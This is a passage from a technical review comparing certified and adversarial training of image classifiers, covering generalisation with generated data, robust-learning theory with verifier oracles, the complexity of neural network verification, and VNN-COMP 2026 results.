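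Certified accuracy rose most where the extra images reduced the benign generalisation gap most. But the extra images did more than correct benign mistakes. SortNet without dropout lost some benign accuracy while its certified accuracy rose by more than 4 points. For LOT, the number of certified test images rose by a net 452 out of 10,000, and 352 of these came from images the earlier network had classified correctly but without a certificate.

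Certified training responded to the extra images differently from adversarial training in two further ways:

- Certified accuracy hardly improved beyond one million generated images, whatever the size of the network. In adversarial training, Altstidl and colleagues note, earlier work gained about 2.5 points by going from one million to 100 million. Their own experiments stopped at 10 million, so the two ranges overlap only in part.
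- Adversarial training gets clearly worse when generated images replace nearly all the real ones. The certified networks suffered much less from this, and training on generated images alone gave better results than training on real images alone.

Altstidl and colleagues found that enough generated images mostly eliminated the benign generalisation gap. SortNet's benign test accuracy was still only about 55% with these images, so its accuracy on the training distribution must also have been low. A lack of data therefore accounts for a few points of the shortfall at 8/255, and the rest must come from the architecture, the optimisation or limits in the data themselves. Architecture clearly matters in the ℓ2 setting, where the LipNeXt network of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reaches 73.2% certified accuracy without generated images, more than LOT reaches with them.

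None of these four networks uses interval training. Altstidl and colleagues also tried MTL-IBP at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with these results for α = 0.5:

| Generated images | Benign, 260 epochs | Certified, 260 epochs | Benign, 520 epochs | Certified, 520 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.69% | 35.08% | 54.68% | 35.95% |
| 100,000 | 57.70% | 32.04% | 55.88% | 34.57% |
| 500,000 | 79.31% | 0.34% | 68.63% | 17.57% |
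| 1 million | failed | failed | 79.10% | 0.54% |
| 10 million | 94.82% | 0.00% | 95.09% | 0.00% |

(The paper's caption has the two accuracies the wrong way round. Where verification took more than 24 hours, the figures cover only the images finished by then.)

Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but their results may instead reflect how the training radius was scheduled. If the code raised the radius on a schedule that stretched with the size of the dataset, ε would have stayed close to zero in the largest runs. This would explain why the result with 10 million images looks like that of ordinary training, with high benign accuracy and no certificates. It would also explain why doubling the length of training roughly cancels the effect of doubling the number of images, with almost the same accuracies after 260 epochs on 500,000 images as after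 520 epochs on a million. Until someone rules out this explanation, the experiment is weak evidence about how interval training responds to more data.

### Distance from the training data

Adversarial and certified training have both produced networks that are less robust on test images farther from the training data. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how far each test image lies from its nearest training images, using features extracted by a neural network instead of raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks gradually lost robustness as this distance grew. Certified training with an early convex relaxation gave very similar results. This makes sense because both kinds of training constrain the network only around the training images. However, distant images may also simply be harder to classify,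 and a correlation can't separate the two explanations.

### Accuracy under the same attack

Certified accuracy puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because verifiers can prove little about the networks it produces. A fairer comparison is to attack both kinds of network and count the images they still classify correctly. In a 2022 workshop abstract, *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, De Bartolomeis and colleagues did this and reported that certified defences had worse accuracy, robustness and fairness than empirical ones. They proposed that this happens because certified training relaxes a large number of non-convex constraints, and because the perturbations align with the "signal", the direction that separates the classes.

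The full study, *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023), followed a year later. It compared four certified training methods with adversarial training, using a computationally intensive version of AutoAttack. The table shows how many percentage points the best certified method fell behind adversarial training.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
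|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75 | up to 2 | 6 in ℓ2; ahead in ℓ∞ |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | up to 25 | up to 15 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | up to 35 | up to 20 |

The tightest relaxation, COAP, did best on CIFAR-10 at these small radii and against ℓ2 attacks on MNIST. The advantage of loose intervals that Jovanović and colleagues described does not hold in these settings.

To test the possible causes, De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared COAP with adversarial training on artificial data: points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, one sphere for each class. The radii of the spheres differed by 20, so a classifier robust to perturbations of length 5 exists. They varied three things:

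- **Alignment:** They let the adversary move only along k random perpendicular directions. As k grew, some direction was more likely to point towards the other class, and COAP fell behind by up to 25 points in benign and 45 points in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the differences reached 15 and 5 points.
- **Radius:** COAP fell further behind as the radius grew, on both the spheres and CIFAR-10.
- **Distance between the classes:** Bringing the spheres closer together increased COAP's deficit to as much as 30 points in benign and 35 points in robust accuracy.

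All three changes also increased the number of unstable ReLUs during training. A relaxation loses precision at unstable ReLUs, so its estimate of the possible outputs can extend across the correct decision boundary. Training then penalises the network for errors that no allowed input causes. Both methods trained on the same 500 points and adversarial training did much better, so a lack of data cannot explain COAP's failure.

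As De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can change the number of unstable ReLUs while keeping everything else fixed, so the experiments do not isolate them as the cause. The alignment test does not isolate the effect of alignment either, because each additional direction also enlarges the set of perturbations available to the adversary.

Later methods have reduced the deficit but not eliminated it. The four methods in the study trained on a verifier's bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes how recent methods combine such bounds with adversarial training. In the benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's accuracy is about 10 points lower than adversarial training's on benign inputs and 5 points lower under attack.

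The order can reverse at larger radii. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* compared methods on CNN7 with the same long training schedule. PGD-10 is adversarial training with a ten-step attack, and Exp-IBP combines the adversarial and IBP losses by multiplying them instead of adding them. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
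|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| IBP | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |

IBP's lead at 16/255 is within measurement uncertainty, but its lead at 24/255 is not. The evidence conflicts at 8/255, where the same paper notes that Gowal and colleagues, and later Mao and colleagues, found certified training ahead of PGD. The outcome seems to depend on the network, the schedule and the tuning. Exp-IBP's 38.4% came with no IBP certificates, because the search selected settings for accuracy under attack.

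These reversals occur on shallow networks, where adversarial training performs far below its best. At 8/255, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75% accuracy under AutoAttack, about twice that of any network in this table. The claim of De Bartolomeis and colleagues therefore still holds for the best available networks on CIFAR-10, but not for every radius and architecture.

### From certified loss to true robustness

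In theory, certified training has an advantage that adversarial training lacks. A generalisation bound for a certified loss also limits the true robust error on new inputs:

> true robust error on new inputs ≤ expected certified loss on new inputs ≤ average certified loss on training inputs + complexity term

Suppose the certified loss equals 1 when the verifier's margin is 0 or less and falls to 0 as the margin rises to some γ. If a network fails anywhere in the box around an input, no valid verifier can prove a positive margin there, so the loss is 1, which gives the inequality on the left. The inequality on the right is an ordinary generalisation bound, which applies because the certified loss is a fixed formula in the input, the label and the weights, with no search for a worst-case input.

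A low attack loss on new inputs gives no such guarantee, because the attack may miss the worst input.

Yin and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. Their certified loss uses a semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. If no coordinate moves by more than ε, a margin can fall by at most ε times the largest possible sum of the absolute values of its gradient.
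2. The gradient depends on which ReLUs are active, so the exact calculation would try every on/off pattern together with every choice of signs for the coordinates.
3. The relaxation replaces each of these two-valued choices with a unit vector and each product of two choices with an inner product. A computer can solve the resulting problem efficiently, and its answer is never too small.

For the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the input (1, 0.5), the true margin falls by 2ε. The lower bound from the semidefinite relaxation falls by (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, and the IBP bound falls by 4ε. With ε = 0.3, the true minimum margin is 0.4, while the semidefinite relaxation guarantees 0.28 and IBP guarantees −0.2.

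The amount the semidefinite relaxation subtracts depends only on the weights, which simplifies the complexity term but makes the bound less precise. For example, when both ReLUs are inactive throughout the box, the output is constant, but the relaxation still subtracts 2.41ε.

A loose relaxation weakens the guarantee because it raises the average certified loss on the training inputs. If the verifier can certify almost none of them, that average is close to 1, and the bound allows a robust error of nearly 100%. This happens with the adversarially trained CNN7 at 2/255, even though attacks fail on most test images. More data cannot help, since the bound cannot fall below the certified error on new inputs. Certified training removes most of this looseness, but only 35% of test images can be certified for the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, so even a perfect bound on its certified loss could not guarantee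 a robust error below 65%.

The complexity term is also far too large for the bound to be informative. An error rate cannot exceed 1, but with the constants in Yin and colleagues' theorem and all 60,000 MNIST training images, the term exceeds 10 for any weights that give even one training image a margin above γ. Scaling up the weights to increase the margins does not help, because it increases the norms in the numerator by the same factor.

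Khim and Loh used a different certified loss, which replaces the network with a transformed one whose ordinary loss is at least the original's worst-case loss. Xiao and colleagues object that the training term differs from the loss that adversarial training minimises, and that the result doesn't bound the robust generalisation gap. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) also makes the second objection. For example, certified error could be 40% on training inputs and 45% on new ones while true robust error is 0% on training inputs and 45% on new ones, a gap of 45 points instead of 5. The first objection largely disappears when certified training minimises the same certified loss that the bound uses. The second matters less if the aim is to predict certified accuracy, because the bound also limits certified error on new inputs.

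The weight-counting argument of Xiao and colleagues should also apply to IBP, with the same product of layer norms. IBP's margin is the output of a larger network that carries the centre and radius of every interval, multiplying the centres by each layer's weight matrix W and the radii by |W|, which has the same Frobenius norm. The resulting bound would probably still be far above 100% for deep networks, and it would not explain why certified training has the smaller gap.

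*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* also uses IBP to study generalisation, but propagates intervals of network parameters instead of intervals around inputs. It uses the resulting limits on the loss of individual examples in its generalisation bounds. These intervals describe uncertainty about the trained parameters, so they do not by themselves limit what an adversary can achieve by changing an input.

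## Would an efficient complete verifier make robust learning possible?

An efficient complete verifier would make robust learning possible in some settings, but the proofs rely on two further conditions. The class of classifiers must contain one that is perfectly robust, and the learner must be able to find a good classifier after a limited number of corrections. Nobody has shown that neural networks trained by gradient descent meet either condition on photographs.

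In their survey, Li, Xie and Li claim that an efficient complete verifier makes generalisable robust training achievable, but they omit both conditions. They cite *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020), whose theorem concerns a different tool from the complete verifiers that researchers run on neural networks.

### The theorem behind the survey's claim

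Ashtiani and colleagues study an adversary that cannot see inside a classifier. It can only submit points and receive the classifier's label for each. They define three properties:

- A perfect adversary finds an adversarial example for every given input that has one.
- A proper adversary submits only allowed perturbations of the given inputs.
- An efficient adversary needs a number of labels that grows at most linearly with the number of inputs. This says nothing about its running time.

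The theorem assumes that such an adversary exists for the class and the chosen perturbations, that some classifier in the class has no robust error, and that the class is properly compressible. A class is properly compressible if any n inputs labelled by one of its members include about VC · log n inputs (where VC is the class's VC dimension) from which a fixed rule can rebuild a member that agrees with all n labels. Many natural classes have this property, but in 2020 it was an open question whether every class of finite VC dimension does.

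Under these assumptions, a learner can reach a robust error of at most τ with a number of training inputs of order

> t · log²t, where t = VC/τ².

For a VC dimension of 10 and a robust error of 5%, t is 4,000 and the formula gives about 275,000 inputs, not counting an unstated constant.

The proof shows that a few training inputs are enough to determine a robust classifier:

1. Let h be the perfectly robust classifier. The adversary attacks h at every training input and collects at most C labels per input. Add these points and labels to the training set.
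2. Take any other classifier in the class that agrees with h on the enlarged set. The adversary would receive the same labels from it, submit the same points and again find nothing. Since the adversary is perfect, this classifier is also robust at every training input.
3. Compress the enlarged set to a few points. Replace each added point with the training input it came from, plus some extra bits that record the adversary's labels and identify the point.
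4. A classifier that a fixed rule can rebuild from so few inputs and bits has little room to overfit, so its robust error on new inputs is also low.

This proof contains no counterexample because h has none. The number of extra bits grows with C, so the stated sample size understates what learning requires if the adversary needs many labels per input.

### What labels alone can reveal

The survey's claim is stronger than what the theorem proves, because the second step of the proof requires an adversary that sees only labels. A complete verifier for neural networks has access to the weights, and it can return different results for two networks that agree on any given finite set of points.

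Linear classifiers with two inputs, which divide the plane along a straight line, show how much this difference matters. If the allowed perturbations form a diamond, as in the ℓ1 norm, any line that cuts the diamond separates its centre from at least one corner. The labels of the centre and the four corners are therefore enough to determine whether the prediction can change. If the perturbations form a disc, as in the ℓ2 norm, a line can cut off a thin sliver between the tested points. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no deterministic procedure can then estimate the robust error from a limited number of labels. A verifier that knows the line only has to calculate the line's distance from the centre.

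Allowing some tolerance solves the problem for the disc. Suppose the procedure must detect every line within distance 1 of the centre and accept every line beyond 1.01, with either answer allowed in between. Then it is enough to label the centre and the 23 corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. But tolerance doesn't help with classifiers that output 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, because no finite number of labels is guaranteed to include that point.

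Robust learning also does not require an efficient adversary. Ashtiani and colleagues show that linear classifiers are robustly learnable under ℓ2 perturbations without one, because both the classifiers and the regions near their boundaries have finite VC dimension.

The same paper separates benign errors from unstable inputs, whose prediction can change under perturbation. Detecting unstable inputs requires no labels, so if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, a learner can use labelled inputs to rule out inaccurate classifiers and unlabelled inputs to rule out unstable ones. Without that assumption, the two error rates are not enough to determine robust error. A classifier that has a benign error of 1/3 and is unstable on 1/3 of inputs can have a robust error anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, depending on how much the two groups of inputs overlap.

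Ashtiani and colleagues also infer from their theorem that if robust learning needs many examples, adversarial examples must be hard to find, so the difficulty of robust learning may not matter against attackers with limited resources. But the theorem rules out only an adversary that succeeds on every vulnerable input of every classifier in the class. It still allows an attacker who succeeds on half of those inputs, or one who uses the network's gradients, as PGD does.

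### Learning from counterexamples

The perfect attack oracle in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) is a closer match for a complete verifier. Given a whole classifier and one labelled input, it either confirms that the classifier is correct under every allowed perturbation or returns a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong. A complete verifier without a time limit does the same.

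Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses the oracle as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the current examples, of which there are none at the start.
2. Verify the classifier at each training input.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a counterexample, add it to the examples with the original input's label and update the classifier.
4. Repeat until the classifier passes at every training input.

The updates come from an online learner, an algorithm that processes examples one at a time. Its mistake bound M is the largest number of errors it can make on any sequence of examples that some classifier in the class labels correctly. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, that classifier labels every counterexample correctly, so the loop stops after at most M corrections. The smallest mistake bound that any learner can guarantee for a class is the class's Littlestone dimension.

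When the loop stops, the robust error on the training set is zero. At most M training inputs led to a correction, and removing any of the others would not have changed the result. As in the compression proof, a few inputs determine the classifier, so it generalises. Achieving a robust error of at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ requires on the order of (M + log(1/δ))/τ training inputs and about M times as many oracle calls.

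### A worked example with 1,000 classifiers

If the loop tests each classifier on fresh inputs, its guarantee can be proved using only elementary probability. Suppose one of the 1,000 classifiers in a class is perfectly robust, but the learner does not know which. The learner predicts by majority vote. When the verifier returns a counterexample to the vote, the learner drops every remaining classifier that gets that point wrong.

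Since the vote was wrong, at least half of the remaining classifiers were wrong too, and the learner drops them. With successive mistakes, the number left falls to at most 500, then 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The learner never drops the perfectly robust classifier, so after nine mistakes it is the only one left and the vote cannot be wrong again. The learner therefore uses at most ten different votes.

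The learner verifies each vote on new labelled inputs, one at a time. A counterexample leads to the next vote. If a vote passes on enough inputs in a row, the learner stops and keeps it. For a robust error below 5% with 95% confidence, the required number is

> (1/0.05) · ln(10/0.05) ≈ 106.

Ten votes with at most 106 inputs each need at most 1,060 inputs in total.

The proof of the guarantee starts with a vote whose robust error is 5% or more. It passes on one new input with probability at most 0.95, and on all 106 independent inputs with probability at most 0.95¹⁰⁶, or about 0.0044. This holds for each vote because the new inputs are independent of the earlier ones, which influence which classifiers take part. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With ten votes, the probability of keeping one with a robust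 error of 5% or more is at most 0.044, which is below 5%.

For a general mistake bound M, the same argument needs at most

> ((M + 1)/τ) · ln((M + 1)/δ)

inputs, up to rounding. The bound that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, proved for learning with such an oracle has the same form. Neither the perturbation radius nor the number of pixels appears in it, because the verifier handles all the perturbations. The verifier's task is harder than usual, however. If the classifiers are neural networks, it has to verify a vote of up to 1,000 networks at once.

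The counterexamples make the search faster, but the result would generalise without them. The learner could instead verify all 1,000 classifiers on the same 199 inputs and keep any that passes on all of them. A given classifier with a robust error of 5% or more passes with probability at most 0.95¹⁹⁹, or about 0.000037, so by the union bound the probability that any such classifier passes is at most about 0.037. This method needs fewer inputs than the loop but up to 199,000 verifier calls instead of 1,060.

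### How many corrections a class may need

For a finite class of N classifiers, majority voting needs at most log₂ N corrections. An infinite class may need an unlimited number. One example is the class of classifiers that label every point on a line positive up to some cut-off and negative beyond it. Suppose the adversary can move positive inputs right as far as a hidden cut-off, and negative inputs left as far as the same cut-off. The learner may find out from each counterexample only whether the hidden cut-off is to the left or right of its current guess. With n possible cut-offs, it needs on the order of log n calls, and with infinitely many, no fixed number is enough, even though the VC dimension is 1 in both cases.

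Montasser and colleagues proved in a 2021 paper that this limit is general. A learner that doesn't know which perturbations are allowed can learn robustly from a perfect attack oracle only if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, even if the learner knows the data distribution exactly. The limit doesn't apply to a known ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255, for which a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning.

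Knowing the allowed perturbations does not make robust learning computationally easy. Montasser and colleagues (2020) describe a method that learns robustly by repeatedly calling an ordinary learner. The number of calls grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of allowed perturbations, which is about 76 million for an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. But the method begins by adding every perturbed version of every training image to the dataset, which no computer could do. They also cite a result by Bubeck and colleagues (2019) that, under plausible assumptions, some problems are easy to learn non-robustly but computationally intractable to learn robustly.

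The guarantees also weaken if no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. The 2021 paper by Montasser and colleagues then gives a simple algorithm whose robust error is at most twice the best in the class, plus τ. If the best possible robust error were 25%, the algorithm would guarantee only a robust error of at most about 50%. A more complicated algorithm removes the factor of two, but the bound on its oracle calls contains 2^m, where m is the number of training inputs. For 1,000 inputs, 2^m is about 10³⁰¹.

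### Using an attack as the oracle

An attack such as PGD can replace the verifier in the loop, but the guarantee then covers only that attack. If a vote withstands PGD on 106 fresh inputs in a row, PGD will probably succeed on fewer than 5% of future inputs. A stronger attack might still succeed on all of them. Montasser and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee for any attack that doesn't change over time, if some classifier in the class withstands it completely.

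They also consider an operator who notices every successful attack on a released classifier, learns the correct label and updates the classifier. At most M attacks can then succeed, which is nine in the example, even if the attacker keeps changing methods. This protection depends on detecting each success, and it does not protect the first M victims.

### When the verifier is incomplete

An incomplete verifier may return neither a proof nor a counterexample. For example, IBP fails to certify the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the input (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3, although the network is robust there. No counterexample exists, so the learner has no point on which to compare the remaining classifiers and no error to correct.

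Both obvious responses fail. If the learner treats the rejection as a mistake and drops the classifiers that voted with the majority, it may drop the perfectly robust one. The limit of nine mistakes then no longer holds. If the learner ignores undecided inputs, it may keep a classifier that is not robust on them. Suppose the verifier cannot decide 30% of inputs, and the vote has a robust error of 5% on the rest. The overall robust error could then be as high as 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%.

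If a sound verifier proves a vote robust on 106 new inputs in a row, the test's probability calculation still applies even if the verifier is incomplete. But with an incomplete verifier, the loop may never reach a vote that passes. A complete verifier with a time limit causes the same problem whenever it runs out of time.

### Learning against the certified loss

A natural fix is to make provable correctness the goal. Let the certified loss be 0 if the verifier proves that the classifier is correct at an input, and 1 otherwise. Suppose also that the verifier can prove one of the 1,000 classifiers correct at every input, which is a stronger assumption than perfect robustness.

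The learner can now verify all 1,000 classifiers on 199 inputs and choose any that has a proof on all of them. The union bound gives the same result as before, this time for certified error. With at least 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of new inputs lack a proof for the chosen classifier, so its robust error is also below 5%.

Majority voting also works. A vote counts as certified at an input if more than half of the remaining classifiers have a proof of the correct label there. These classifiers all give the correct label throughout the box, so the vote does too. If half or fewer have a proof, the learner drops the classifiers without one, which again removes at least half. The limits are still nine failures, ten votes and 1,060 inputs. But the learner has to verify each remaining classifier separately, which takes up to about 211,000 verifier calls. With a counterexample, it would only need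 to run each classifier on one point.

For a finite class, then, the extension to incomplete verifiers that the survey leaves to future work can be proved in a few lines. The assumption that the class contains a fully certifiable classifier is harder to justify. The approximation theorem of Baader and colleagues turns a robust network into one that IBP can verify, but the new network may be far too large to belong to the class. In practice, interval training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 reaches a certified accuracy of only about 35%.

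The learner can also drop the assumption and choose the classifier with the highest certified accuracy on a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 8,478 inputs are enough for the chosen classifier's certified accuracy to be within 5 percentage points of the best in the class, with 95% confidence. If the best classifier has a certified accuracy of 35%, the chosen one has at least 30%. A classifier can therefore be guaranteed to generalise and still have low certified accuracy, and the guarantee doesn't help to close the gap with benign accuracy.

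### What remains unproved for neural networks

In principle, the finite argument covers neural networks, because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network with ten million 32-bit weights has at most 2^320,000,000 possible settings. The union bound requires about 4.4 billion training images, all of them certified, to guarantee a robust error below 5% for such a network. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it gives the same guarantee only for networks with at most 112 weights. Like the capacity bounds for deep networks, this bound is far too weak to explain what happens in practice.

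The search is also infeasible, because nobody can verify every setting of ten million weights or take a vote among them. Training therefore relies on gradient descent, which has no known mistake bound for deep networks. A step that corrects one counterexample can undo earlier corrections, and in general nothing ensures that training ends with every training input certified. The convergence theorem for interval training ensures this only for one hidden layer and extremely small radii.

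The whole argument does work for linear classifiers. Montasser and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, based on the ellipsoid method from optimisation, that uses a perfect attack oracle to efficiently learn a linear classifier robust to a broad range of perturbations. An efficient verifier alone would not give a similar result for neural networks, because they would still lack an efficient learner.

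The compression argument doesn't easily extend to adversarial or certified training either. CycleRobust generalises because only a few training inputs ever change the classifier. Adversarial and certified training use every image in every epoch, and each image can affect the weights. To apply the argument, someone would have to show that a small subset of the images leads to the same network, or to one with nearly the same predictions.

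Another approach would be to show that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the space of possible weights. If training on 50,000 images certifies all of them and always ends in a set, fixed before anyone sees the data, of at most about 2^3,600 networks, the union bound guarantees a certified error below 5%. Yu and colleagues inferred that adversarial training implicitly restricts its solutions, but nobody has identified such a set or shown that it contains networks with high certified accuracy.

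## How close are real verifiers to efficient and complete?

The best complete verifiers now settle most of the problems in the field's annual competition, including some on a network with 138 million parameters. They are less reliable on the networks that matter most for certified accuracy. On six recent networks with certified training, a leading verifier ran out of time on 5% of test images, and on 14% for the hardest network. No complete verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP, but little follows from this about how fast verifiers can be on the networks that training produces.

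### Why exact verification is hard

A verifier that was both fast and complete could solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. To turn a formula into a network, give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let it compute

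> g(x) = Σ over clauses ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's three literals) + Σ over inputs (distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1).

A literal is xᵢ, or 1 − xᵢ if the clause negates the variable. A few ReLUs per input are enough to compute the distances, so the network is small and needs only one hidden layer.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, g is 0 at that assignment. If none does, g is at least 1 everywhere. In that case, rounding every coordinate of x to 0 or 1 gives a point that violates some clause, so that clause's three literals are all 0 there. At x itself, each literal is higher by at most the distance its coordinate moved. The clause's ReLU is therefore at least 1 minus the three distances, and the second sum adds those distances back.

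Suppose the network predicts the positive class when g is above ½. The box of radius ½ around the input whose coordinates are all ½ contains a point the network classifies as negative exactly when the formula has a solution, so a complete verifier would solve the 3-SAT problem.

We can use the same network to show that approximating the robust radius is no easier. Suppose a fast verifier could always certify at least 1% of the true robust radius. If the formula has no solution, the network is robust at every radius, so the verifier would certify radius 1. If the formula has a solution, no valid proof for radius 1 exists, so the verifier would not certify it. Checking whether the verifier certifies radius 1 would again solve 3-SAT, and the argument works for any fixed fraction. Li and colleagues state this limit in their survey.

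Deciding whether a counterexample exists is also a problem in NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this by guessing which ReLUs are active, then using linear programming to check quickly whether a matching counterexample exists. The original proof guessed the input itself. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this fails without a limit on how many digits the input needs, although the proof's conclusion was correct.

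According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification is NP-complete even for networks with only four neurons per layer, because a deep enough network can carry out a long computation using four numbers at a time.

These results concern the worst network of each size. Only experiments can show whether networks trained on photographs are among those that are hard to verify.

### Branch and bound, step by step

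Verifying the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the input (1, 0.5) requires a split once ε reaches 0.45. At that ε, the true minimum of the output is 0.1, so the network is robust. The first ReLU is stable because x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.6, but the second is undecided because x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.4 to 1.4.

| Step | Inputs covered | Output there | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
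| 1 | whole box | linear relaxation | −0.1 | undecided |
| 2 | x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₂ | 0.1 | proved |
| 3 | x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 0.6 | proved |

The relaxation alone fails, but one split completes the proof. This split would not help interval bounds, because in the case x₁ ≥ x₂, IBP still bounds the two sums separately and returns 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8. Verifiers that split ReLUs therefore need bounds that track how neurons depend on the inputs.

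With k undecided ReLUs, repeated splitting gives at most 2^k cases. That is about a million cases for 20 undecided ReLUs and about 10¹⁵ for 50, which would take 36 years at a million cases per second. Each ReLU that training makes stable halves this maximum. The actual number is usually far smaller, because the verifier stops splitting a case once its lower bound is positive, and one split can also stabilise other ReLUs.

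Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed, but each bound takes longer to compute. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes how the leading tools came to use fast linear bounds, with extra terms for constraints such as x₁ ≥ x₂. In α,β-CROWN, the best-known of these tools, α stands for adjustable slopes in the relaxation and β for the weights on the split constraints. The verifier tunes them by gradient ascent and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

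### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property to verify and a time limit. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG-16. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16.

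| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

A team at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It still solved nearly half the instances, but mostly by finding counterexamples.

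The headline share of instances solved depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances from the sentence classifiers, which have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without them, its share is 90.9%. Its share was 80% on residual networks for CIFAR-100, where the benchmark's proposers had removed the images that simple linear bounds could verify. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the large VGG-16 network, some of which let only a few pixels change.

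Two of the benchmarks are relevant to the theory. One turns random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much like the construction above. Four tools solved all 100 instances, even though such formulas can have up to 10³⁰ possible assignments. The other, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The two leading tools still solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

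A "proved" result in the competition is also weaker than a checked proof, because the organisers accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found 123. The proposers had removed images on which attacks succeeded, so a faulty verifier could have made the same claim without a penalty. Across the regular track, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 results and α,β-CROWN for one. Even a correct proof over the real numbers may not hold for the network as a computer runs it, because floating-point arithmetic rounds.

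### Networks with certified training that resist verification

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, proposed a benchmark called "Challenging Certified Training 2026". He trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below is certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out, which is the most that a perfect verifier could certify.

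| Setting | Network | Benign | Certified | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
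| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The first network has higher benign and certified accuracy than the best 2/255 result in the earlier comparisons. The wide network in the next row has lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be higher. Slow verification may therefore hide progress in training at this radius. The 2,994 verification attempts that timed out took about 35 days of computing time.

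At 8/255, the verifier accounts for little of the gap between certified and benign accuracy. A perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by less than 1.4 points, leaving it about 20 points below the same network's benign accuracy.

For the competition, Kaulen grouped the images by how long α,β-CROWN took to solve them. From each network he drew two images solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out, for 60 instances in total. The competition allowed six hours for the whole set, an average of six minutes per instance.

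| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
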